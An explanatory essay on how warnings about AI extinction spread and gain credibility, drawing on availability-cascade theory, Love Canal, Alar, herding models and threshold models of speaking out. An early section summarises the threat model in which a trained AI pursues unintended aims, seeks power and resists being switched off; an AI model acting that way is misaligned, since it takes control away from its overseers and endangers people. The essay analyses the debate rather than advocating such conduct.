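# How public warnings about AI extinction spread, and how they gain or lose credibility

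## What do the warnings say, and what is an availability cascade?

Since the 2000s, a growing number of people, many of them artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. These warnings concern systems more powerful than any that exist, so almost nobody who hears them can check them directly, and most people rely on what others seem to think. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave an influential account of how millions of people come to share a belief about a danger that hardly any of them have examined. Their main cases were a waste dump, a pesticide and a plane crash.

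### The content of the warnings

The warnings usually rest on the following argument. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train these systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than programming in their aims directly, and have no reliable way to check which aims result. This hardly matters with a weak system, because its makers can notice a fault and switch it off. A system that plans better than its makers is harder to correct, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. If such a system pursued an aim that nobody intended, people could lose control of it and die as a side effect. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious. Critics dispute each step, including whether anyone will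 build such systems soon and whether they would have stable aims at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued along these lines since the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, gave a similar warning when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, and Prospect pointed out in a critical essay that it was not new. Stories of artificial beings that turn on people are older still. In a 1920 play by Karel Čapek, robots wipe out humanity.

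People who discuss the warnings often give a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Such a figure is a statement of belief, because there are no past cases from which to compute it. Two people who both say 10 per cent may have different periods in mind, or disagree about whether a world in which humans survive but lose control counts as doom.

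Plenty of people worry about AI for other reasons, and a person can dismiss the extinction claim and still be very alarmed about AI. Prospect lists harms already under way, including the theft of intellectual property, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. It also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar at University College London, who thinks rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from governing the technology that exists.

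### From a mental shortcut to a cascade

Kuran and Sunstein start from the finding that people often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It saves effort and often works, but it fails when ease of recall has little to do with frequency. For example, people overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the news covers heavily, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma.

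This shortcut is hard to apply to extinction by AI, because nobody can remember an instance. People may instead recall a film, a news story about a smaller accident, or nothing at all, so their guesses may be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to AI itself. Kuran and Sunstein also list traits that make a risk of a given size harder to accept. Extinction by AI has many of them, since the danger is new, involuntary, irreversible, human-made and poorly understood. Two other traits make it easier to accept, because the harm lies in the future and no such accident has happened before.

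A mental shortcut becomes a social process when people get their examples from each other. Somebody voices a fear, which makes the danger easier for listeners to picture. Some of them repeat it, and the danger becomes easier for the next group to picture. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing loop an availability cascade. Their definition requires some people's alarm to cause alarm in others, so it excludes cases where millions of people react separately to the same dreadful event.

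Part of the loop is informational. Suppose Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but no information of his own, so he goes along with Ames. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone but takes the two of them seriously, and Douglas accepts what the other three accept. When Entin hears of it, he reasons that four friends cannot all be wrong. This is an informational cascade, which economists have modeled formally since the early 1990s. Entin counts four opinions when there may have been only one, and that one may have been a guess.

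The rest is a reputational cascade, in which people voice a belief, or keep quiet, to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they think. An official who considers a waste spill harmless may still make worried speeches about it, because staying calm would look callous. This is preference falsification, which means publicly misstating one's private views because of social pressure. Strictly, Kuran and Sunstein use that term only when people misstate what they want, and use "knowledge falsification" when people misstate what they believe to be true.

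These motives reinforce each other. A resident who hears the official's speech does not know that the official is pretending, and takes the speech as evidence. Meanwhile doubters fall silent, so other people stop hearing their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein call this an unavailability cascade. Eventually the doubt no longer occurs to anyone, so nobody has to suppress it.

A cascade requires most people to lack reliable information of their own. They must also differ in how readily they respond to others, or they would all move at once. The resulting consensus can be wide but fragile, because so little information supports it. Two countries with the same facts can also reach different views. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which the French widely accepted while many Americans feared it.

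### Love Canal and Alar

Their longest case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls in New York State. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. More than 200 houses were built nearby, and a school and a playground were built on the canal site. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. A commission that monitored the Great Lakes found an insecticide in Lake Ontario fish, state officials identified Love Canal as a major source, and the local press began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the result in early 1978 and judged that these levels posed no threat.

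In June 1978 the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. Kuran and Sunstein treat her as a leading availability entrepreneur, their term for anyone who tries to start a cascade to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. The health department gave residents figures without explaining what they meant. One mother of three sick children took the numbers on her sheet as the reason they were ill, and neighbours who had been feuding began comparing air readings.

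Officials followed in August 1978, when the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and urged residents to stay out of their basements. President Jimmy Carter declared another within days, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at state expense. Scientists who re-examined the evidence that month thought the danger was exaggerated, and Carey toned down his statements. In early 1979, however, Congress received new studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. Anyone who questioned them risked being accused of helping a cover-up.

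A 1980 study for the Justice Department found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before the EPA's peer review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page in May. A panel chosen by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no visible effect. Also in May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which paid for the clean-up of hazardous waste sites. The law called for $1.6 billion over five years, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

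The EPA had been drafting such a law before the story broke, so Kuran and Sunstein attribute it only partly to the panic, though they think the publicity was crucial. They mostly object that the response was out of proportion to the risk. In 1982, an EPA study of 6,000 samples found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal, and other reviews found no abnormal pattern of illness. By Kuran and Sunstein's count, tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and governments spent very little on it.

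The 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, moved faster. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used incomplete results from rodent tests to calculate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. Television's *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a red apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. Demand for apples had collapsed by the time of the EPA's first announcement, and growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States that year. Kuran and Sunstein stress how hard it was for any official to ask for patience once children's lives seemed to be at stake. They also mention, in a footnote, that David Rall and Philip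 Landrigan had defended the science behind the scare.

### Were the residents of Love Canal wrong?

Fjelland (2016), in *When Laypeople are Right and Experts are Wrong*, gives the opposite account of Love Canal, in which the residents were right and the experts were wrong. The health department assumed that the chemicals had spread evenly outwards from the canal. After moving the nearest families, it compared the rest of the neighbourhood, as one group, with a similar population elsewhere and found no significant difference in health. Meanwhile, Gibbs had put a pin in a map for every house where someone reported illness. The pins formed narrow lines, and old photographs showed that these lines followed stream beds that had since been filled in. Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher, worked with the homeowners' association to interview 1,140 residents and sorted the houses into "wet homes",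 on or near the old stream beds, and "dry homes". Women in the wet homes had three times as many miscarriages.

Fjelland argues that a study that lumps affected and unaffected households together can miss a real effect, so a report of no significant difference is reassuring only if the study would probably have detected a real difference. He thinks the department's study probably would not have detected one.

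He does not discuss Kuran and Sunstein, but the two accounts seem to conflict over the same data. The ailments that Paigen counted, among them miscarriages, urinary infections and psychiatric cases, closely match those in the 1979 studies that Kuran and Sunstein regard as thoroughly discredited. Interviews among frightened neighbours could inflate a count of illnesses, but that would explain a gap between wet and dry homes only if people in the wet homes were more frightened or were questioned more closely. This is possible, since Gibbs's map came before the survey.

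Later health records do not settle the matter. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, nobody had studied mortality among the former residents. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 of them from 1979 to 1996 and did not detect a difference between their overall mortality and that of the state or the county, although at least one narrower comparison with the state showed a raised rate. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, identified 304 cancer diagnoses among 5,052 residents and found raised rates for some cancers. With so few diagnoses spread across many kinds of cancer, chance could have strongly affected the individual rates. Several members of the team worked for the state health department, whose earlier reassurances were part of the dispute.

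In *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, Clapp (2009) credits the evacuation of Love Canal and similar cases elsewhere with prompting the hearings that led to the Superfund law, and says Love Canal served as a warning signal to other communities. Kuran and Sunstein regard much the same chain of events as a costly error.

Kuran and Sunstein anticipated this kind of dispute. They write that their theory doesn't depend on the examples they selected, and that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response is disputing one example, not the theory. That seems right. Whether or not the old stream beds carried poison, residents learned from one another, doubters had reason to keep quiet, and the press amplified the fear.

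### Why a cascade can be right

When a belief has spread through a cascade, the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence that it is true, because many of them believe it partly because others do. The belief may still be true, but the case for it rests on whatever evidence the first believers had and any that has emerged since.

Availability cascades can form around well-founded beliefs as well as false alarms. Kuran and Sunstein's longer list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights, the campaign against smoking and the sudden fall of communism. But they chose their main cases to show governments responding to something other than sound evidence, so a reader who remembers only Love Canal and Alar will associate cascades with false alarms. In a footnote, they admit to exploiting their readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic.

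Kuran and Sunstein do not think that people who join a cascade are fools. It makes sense for a person with little information to listen to people who may know more. Caring about one's reputation is not irrational either, and they call a complete lack of such concern "a mark of sociopathy". A voter who hears that a Nobel-winning computer scientist fears extinction from AI cannot check the claim, but she can reasonably give some weight both to it and to the experts who scoff. Even if each person behaves sensibly in this way, the group can still end up badly wrong.

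Cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns to start them often help by rousing the public over problems that have festered for years, and their proposed reforms target only harmful cascades. They ask readers to suppose that global warming is a serious problem but that others treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. People who privately agree will keep quiet, and the critical mass for action will be slow to form. Starting a cascade in that situation would break the silence. Kuran and Sunstein make much the same argument about second-hand smoke, at a time when people who complained about it seemed prissy.

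That kind of silence can also spread through a cascade. Whole nations may become convinced that their environment is clean simply because everyone seems to think so, and people can remain ignorant of a real danger because the press neglects it. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a prominent newspaper columnist who declares the worries about Love Canal unjustified. A woman who is privately convinced of the danger pretends to be calm because the columnist could damage her career. Her pretence makes the alarming evidence a little less available to everyone else. If enough people do the same, most of a society may dismiss a grave risk.

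The same could happen with AI. A politician who has never looked into the question may dismiss extinction because everyone she respects does, and an engineer who worries about it may laugh along because the worry sounds like science fiction. Prospect complains of the opposite pressure, in which interviewers believe people from the industry too readily and ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Both pressures can exist at once in different circles. Kuran and Sunstein found that American lawyers suffered in some circles for defending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, and in others for criticising it.

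## How can a belief, or a silence, spread without new evidence?

In Kuran and Sunstein's story of the waste dump, Entin treated the agreement of four friends as strong evidence, although perhaps only one of them had any. Economists and sociologists have used simple mathematical models to work out how far such a mistake can go. In some models people say what they think but learn too little from one another, while in others they keep their views to themselves. The mathematics is the same whether the view that spreads is that AI could kill everyone or that the idea is absurd.

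### Copying in a queue

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of an informational cascade. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduce their model with the example of a good academic paper that becomes unpublishable because each new referee hears of the earlier rejections, even if only the first referee judged it purely on its contents.

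To put numbers on the model, suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before anyone looks into it. Each member of a group privately receives one clue, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Whether one person's clue is right doesn't affect whether anyone else's is. The members then announce "dangerous" or "safe", one after another. Each hears the earlier announcements but sees only her own clue, and cares only about being right. A speaker who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own clue.

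The first speaker has only her own clue, so she announces it. If the second speaker's clue agrees, he says the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and he goes with his own clue. Either way, listeners can work out both clues from the first two announcements. If both speakers say "dangerous", their clues make danger about 84 per cent likely. Even if the third speaker's clue points to "safe", it cancels only one of the other two. Danger is still 70 per cent likely, so she says "dangerous". She would have said so whatever her clue was, so listeners learn nothing from her. The fourth speaker is therefore in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues define an informational cascade as a situation in which what people do no longer depends on their own information.

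The group copies the wrong answer about 16 per cent of the time. The first two clues are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they disagree, and the next two speakers start afresh. Once one view leads by two, the probability that it is wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09). A cascade tends to start early. Five pairs of speakers in a row would disagree only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so a group of ten almost always ends up copying. The exact figures depend on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and his co-authors have undecided people toss a coin, and by their formula the copied view is wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

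An error rate of 16 per cent is better than the 30 per cent a person would face by trusting her clue alone, so each person does well to copy. But the group does much worse than it could have. If a hundred people wrote down their clues and counted them, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Even in a group of five, if the first two clues point to "dangerous" and the next three to "safe", all five people say "dangerous", although anyone who could see all five clues would put the chance of danger at 30 per cent.

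The chance of danger is 84 per cent after the second speaker, and a hundred more endorsements don't change it. A newspaper reader who mistook all 102 endorsements for independent judgements would calculate the odds of danger as a 38-digit number to one. The same mistake would mislead her just as badly if 102 people had said "safe".

If people expect anyone who saw a danger to mention it, they will count a quiet colleague as one more person who thinks there is no danger. Similarly, people in a well-known experiment stayed in a room that was filling with smoke when those around them did not react.

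People also differ in how much they know, and Bikhchandani and colleagues find that small differences matter a great deal. Suppose that the first speaker's clue is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. A second speaker whose clue disagrees will defer to her, as will everyone after him, so the whole group follows a single clue that is wrong 29 per cent of the time. If the first speaker's clue is right only 69 per cent of the time, the second speaker trusts his own, and later speakers are better off because they hear two judgements instead of one. An eminent scientist who speaks early about extinction, either to warn of it or to dismiss it, may have a similar effect on an audience, because people who might have used their own judgement defer instead.

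### Tests in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had people play a version of this game. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and then guessing the urn aloud, and they earned money if they were correct. A guess based on a single draw alone would be right two times in three.

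Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, or about 73 per cent. In the rest, people did not follow the earlier guesses as the theory predicts. With draws of this quality, the calculation above implies that one cascade in five will be wrong, since (1/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) is 20 per cent. Nobody in the experiment had a reputation to protect or anyone to placate, so the desire to be right was enough to make many people set their own evidence aside.

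Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that paid people for conforming to what others reported. They had in mind proceedings in which a person can gain by agreeing with the rest. They too observed substantial cascades.

Experience seems to offer some protection against cascades. *Information Cascades: Evidence from an Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* found that market professionals judged the quality of public signals better than students did and formed fewer cascades. AI researchers probably lack this advantage when they assess the risk of extinction, because traders repeatedly learn whether their judgements were right, whereas no researcher has ever had a forecast of human extinction confirmed or refuted. Urn experiments are also unusually simple. Participants knew exactly how reliable a draw was, and the sequences were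 short, so such experiments cannot show whether a mistaken consensus would last for years.

### The price of speaking first

The people in the queue are sincere, so a different model is needed for people who have made up their minds and still say nothing. Its main idea comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for her. His running example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applies the idea to strikes and to people who sit through a boring lecture because too few others have left. Teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. A speaking threshold is a person's threshold for making a public statement.

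Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asks why people who hate their government support it in public. In his model, the side a person takes depends on her reputation and her integrity. Reputation matters because supporters of a cause reward each other with company, approval and a sense of importance, and the reward grows with their number. Integrity matters because she suffers when she misrepresents her private preference, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot. Kuran calls this preference falsification, and the further her public position is from her private one, the more she suffers. He uses this to explain why the Shah of Iran's followers did not all desert him at once in 1978. Those who sincerely preferred him found it hardest to pretend otherwise, and some held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

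A person who weighs honesty against reputation may speak only after enough others have. Suppose a researcher privately thinks her colleagues are wrong about AI, whether they are too worried or not worried enough. Being honest in public is worth 70 points to her. She loses 100 points of reputation if she speaks first, and one point less for each person who has already spoken. She stays quiet until 31 colleagues have spoken and then joins them, though her opinion hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new about AI.

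Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people who watch each other. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. If we replace his rioters with speakers, the person with threshold 0 speaks even if no one else has. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

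If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. The other 99 people's thresholds are unchanged, and the average has risen from 49.5 to 49.51.

Real thresholds do not form a neat ladder like the one in this example, but Granovetter gives a rule that works for any group. The share of people who will have spoken by the next step equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share who have spoken so far. In symbols, r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share who have spoken by step t and F(r) is the share with thresholds at or below r. The process stops when r and F(r) are equal. Granovetter then considers a more natural group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how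 much people differ, is 12, about four people eventually speak under his rule. If it is 13, practically everyone does. The average person is equally reluctant in both groups, but the second group has a few more people with low thresholds, enough to keep the process going.

### When people hide their views, what can listeners learn?

Granovetter imagines newspapers describing his first crowd as a mob of radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Both descriptions would be wrong because the crowds are almost identical, and he warns that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what their group does. If one AI researcher in a hundred speaks publicly about extinction, the other 99 may think she is wrong, or they may agree with her and be waiting for more people to speak. If all hundred speak, some may be doing so mainly because the rest did. Telling these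 cases apart requires something like an anonymous survey.

The two models also affect each other, because listeners in the queue assume that speakers are sincere. Suppose that "dangerous" is the fashionable answer, and that each of the first two speakers has a 50 per cent chance of giving it to keep up appearances, whatever their clue. Both say "dangerous". A listener who takes them at their word puts the chance of danger at 84 per cent, as before. A listener who knows about the pressure should put it at only 63 per cent, and should follow her own clue if it points to "safe". An unfashionable answer keeps its full weight, because nobody gives it to please the crowd. One person who says "safe" in that setting therefore outweighs two who say "dangerous", and where it is fashionable to laugh at the warnings, one warning outweighs two dismissals. The 50 per cent is an invented figure. In practice,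 listeners rarely know how much pressure a speaker was under, and they are likely to misjudge it most in professions other than their own.

Hidden opinions also make sudden changes hard to foresee. Kuran collects predictions that well-placed people made shortly before three revolutions. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, and he left Iran 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was publicly predicting the monarchy's imminent collapse, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that he expected the Shah to survive. Predicting these revolutions required knowing how many people would act if a few acted first, and that information was scattered among millions of people who had reason to conceal it.

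Once the change comes, it looks inevitable. People freely voice complaints that were dangerous a month earlier, and historians have plenty of material from which to construct a cause. Explanations of why a warning about AI suddenly caught on, as one did in September 2026, face the same difficulty, because the conditions that seem to explain it may have been present for years without effect. Kuran's argument accounts persuasively for the surprise, but it also makes his theory hard to test, because an observer can nearly always suggest a suitable set of hidden thresholds after the event. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model can account for political cascades that are possible but rare. History books are a poor guide to how rare they are, since they describe the uprisings that spread and mostly omit the small disturbances that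 ended the same evening.

A change in public opinion does not end preference falsification. Kuran notes that revolutionary governments invariably turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. Their leaders remember how quickly the last regime lost its support and fear that an opposition would grow just as fast. Any newly dominant opinion can silence people in milder ways. People who openly doubted the warnings when doubt was the norm may go quiet once alarm becomes respectable, and the new consensus would then be no better a guide to private opinion than the old one.

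### Why different circles settle on different answers

Most people watch only a few others. Kuran and Sunstein call a cascade local when it stays within a region, a section of the population or a core of activists. Suppose the 100 people in the threshold example are split between two companies, with thresholds 0 to 49 at the first and 50 to 99 at the second, and each person counts only colleagues. Everyone at the first company speaks and nobody at the second does, although all 100 would have spoken if they had been watching one another. A visitor would probably conclude that the two companies have opposite beliefs about the risk.

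Informational cascades can also divide people. Suppose two isolated groups each go through the queue with clues that are right 70 per cent of the time. If both reach a cascade, they will settle on opposite answers about 26 per cent of the time, even if neither group is more foolish or biased than the other. When the groups meet, each can point to its members' unanimity, which on both sides may rest on two people's clues.

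This may be part of why people who work on AI safety can find extinction an obvious concern while people in a neighbouring field find it an embarrassing one. But people also choose their employers and friends partly for their opinions, so a group can be unanimous because those who disagreed never joined, or left. Agreement within a group therefore does not by itself show that a cascade produced it.

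### Where the models fit the argument about AI badly

People in the queue see what others chose but not why. In the debate about AI, the reasons are in books, papers and interviews, where anyone can look for a weak step. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see each other's clues as well as their choices. Every clue then joins a common pool, and enough contrary clues will change the group's choice. A researcher who publishes a rebuttal adds to such a pool. Most of the public lacks the time or training to assess a technical dispute and mainly learns who is on which side, so the queue describes them better than it describes researchers. Even researchers have to choose which arguments to spend time on, and they choose partly by watching colleagues.

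The people in the queue also reveal less than they know because they can say only "dangerous" or "safe". After two announcements of "dangerous", a third speaker would put the chance of danger at 93 per cent if her clue agreed and 70 per cent if it disagreed, so she would say "dangerous" either way. If she stated her number, everyone could infer her clue. Bikhchandani and his co-authors mention a result by another economist, Lee, that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. This is a point in favour of asking people for a p(doom) instead of which side they are on, but only if they report a figure of their own. When Hinton called Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent "not unreasonable", listeners learned less than they would have from a number he had reached before hearing Hubinger's.

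These results can still apply to AI, even though people don't speak about it in a fixed order, because what matters is that some people choose after seeing what others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that similar results hold when people see only the last few choices or a running total. They also suggest that a group might do better if it hid the early choices until a number of people had made theirs. A survey that collects everyone's answers before publishing any does roughly this. Real people can also wait, speak twice or change their minds, and some of this helps the group learn. But everyone is tempted to wait, because a person who waits can benefit from the judgement of whoever goes first.

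A more serious difficulty is that people's evidence is neither equally reliable nor independent. An engineer who trains AI models, a philosopher who studies how a system with badly chosen aims might behave and an economist who doubts that progress will continue all know different things, and nobody can say whose evidence is best. Ten researchers who became worried after reading the same book provide something closer to one piece of evidence than ten, as do ten who stopped worrying after reading the same rebuttal. The figure of 70 per cent was an assumption that made the arithmetic easy. Nobody knows the true figure for judgements about extinction, or whether it is better than a coin toss. So the 16 per cent applies only to the example and should not be read as the chance that the warnings, or the dismissals, are wrong.

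When applied to AI, the threshold model is least accurate for the few people whose words carry the most weight. Kuran assumes that each citizen ignores the effect of her own stance on the outcome, because one voice among millions changes almost nothing. That is reasonable for a shopkeeper in Tehran but less so for a senior scientist at a frontier lab, whose statement may reach legislators within a day. If she believes that speaking could help prevent a catastrophe or a damaging panic, she has more reason to speak, which lowers her threshold.

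### How easily a cascade breaks

A wrong cascade in the queue lasts forever if nothing disturbs it, but a small disturbance can be enough, because the consensus rests on two clues however many people have joined. If a laboratory publishes a contrary finding worth exactly one private clue, the lead of two shrinks to one. The next speaker whose own clue is contrary then finds the evidence tied and follows that clue, so her announcement is informative again. The group may still return to its old view, but with more evidence behind it. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, where people settle ties by tossing a coin, a public signal slightly weaker than one person's clue is enough. A late speaker whom others know to be unusually well informed can have the same effect.

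They also calculate how much an occasional public signal helps. If private clues are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. But they prove that a weak public signal released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it changes the first choices and makes them less informative to everyone who follows. They give the example of oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol, fell out of favour after a contrary study, and then turned out to be moderately effective.

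In one of their cases, farmers in a New Mexico village took up a hybrid corn and then almost entirely abandoned it. The corn yielded three times as much as their old seed, and the share of farmers who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

The villagers could taste the corn, but evidence about whether a future AI system would kill people is much harder to get, and people often disagree about which way it points. If an AI system misbehaves and is then shut down, one person may see a first sign of catastrophe and another may see proof that the safeguards work. The encouraging result about public signals assumes that each signal is more likely to favour the truth than not and that everyone reads it the same way. Where these assumptions fail, a cascade about AI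 could continue despite many pieces of news.

Social pressure makes a consensus even harder to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity enforced by sanctions grows stronger as more people conform, whereas a purely informational cascade is no stronger after a million people than after three. New evidence may change the mind of someone who copied others because she did not know what to think. It does much less to make an engineer speak up if she already has a view but fears ridicule, since another technical report may only confirm what she believes. She is more likely to speak after seeing a colleague do so and keep his job.

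## What does it cost to warn about AI extinction, or to dispute the warning?

Before 2023, AI researchers who talked about human extinction mostly risked embarrassment. Later, some people also had a great deal of money at stake. An engineer who stays quiet until a colleague has spoken up and kept his job is guessing at the penalty for speaking. People who dispute the warnings also say they are penalized, and most of the evidence on both sides consists of such complaints.

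### Why AI researchers avoided the subject

In the spring of 2023, a reporter at a White House press conference asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing. David Krueger opened *Facing AI extinction*, a comment article in New Scientist that April, with her laughter and asked why so many of his fellow AI researchers also dismissed the idea.

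Krueger's answer draws on his own career. Before 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he had decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. He later said that many of the experts did not know the arguments.

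AI research has a history of broken promises. Some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, according to Prospect, but no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. More than once, funding and interest dried up in what researchers call an AI winter. Krueger says that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. At that time, anyone who worried about extinction also seemed to believe the old promises. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worry science fiction. The worry was also easier to dismiss because no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

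In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction by AI at length. They suggest that sensational press coverage, which leaned on films and novels, put some academics off the subject, and that computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their inventions might do. They also suggest a reason unrelated to stigma. Work that might prevent extinction usually helps with smaller problems too, and researchers tend to justify it by those problems because they are more concrete. A researcher worried about extinction could therefore write the same introduction as one who only wants safer cars, so it is hard to tell from published papers whether embarrassment keeps researchers from mentioning extinction.

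Critch and Krueger also consider poor discussion of AI risk a danger in itself, because a society that cannot discuss a risk properly may fail to deal with it. Besides the association with science fiction, they worry that the subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has in the United States. They also worry that researchers might withhold information they consider too dangerous to share, and that too many unreasonable alarms could discredit the reasonable ones. They cite a 2013 paper by Brysse and colleagues arguing that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do likewise, the public hears lower figures than the researchers believe. Later measurements can show that a climate projection was too low, but there is not yet a comparable way to check a p(doom).

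Krueger co-wrote both accounts, so they are not independent, and he takes the danger seriously. A researcher who doesn't might reply that the field ignored the arguments because they were weak. Both explanations could be true of different people, and a historian would have trouble telling which applied to whom, because people who laugh at an idea seldom record whether they had examined it.

### Who has the most to lose?

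Senior experts often seem to give cautious advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*. In their model, an expert has private evidence about whether a risky option, such as an innovative medical procedure, will succeed. She recommends either that option or a safe one. Her employer always follows safe advice, and follows risky advice more often if she has a good reputation. If the employer tries the risky option, everyone sees the result, and her reputation rises or falls accordingly. Otherwise it does not change.

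A visible success gains her reputation G plus any extra reward b, while a visible failure loses her reputation L. If she thinks the probability of success is p, the risky recommendation is worth making when p(G + b) > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(G + b + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is no extra reward and that a little-known expert would gain 10 points from a success and lose 5 from a failure. That expert recommends the risky option once its chance of success passes one in three. An eminent expert has less to gain, because people already think highly of her, and more to lose. If she would gain 5 points and lose 20, she waits until the chance reaches 80 per cent. She therefore recommends risky options less often than the little-known expert, but the ones she recommends succeed more often.

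Much of this depends on Lukyanov and Vlasova's assumption that the higher an expert's standing, the more a failure hurts her relative to how much a success helps her. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, in which case eminence may make experts bolder. People are more likely to act on what an eminent expert says, but in the model this doesn't make her more cautious, because it raises the chances of the gain and the loss in equal proportion.

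The paper is about advice to organisations and does not discuss AI, but its argument can be extended by treating a public warning of extinction as the risky recommendation. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to credit the expert. If people heed her and it doesn't happen, many will conclude that there was never any danger. G is then close to zero, and without an extra reward the cutoff becomes L/L, or 100 per cent. An expert who cared only about her reputation would therefore warn only if she were certain.

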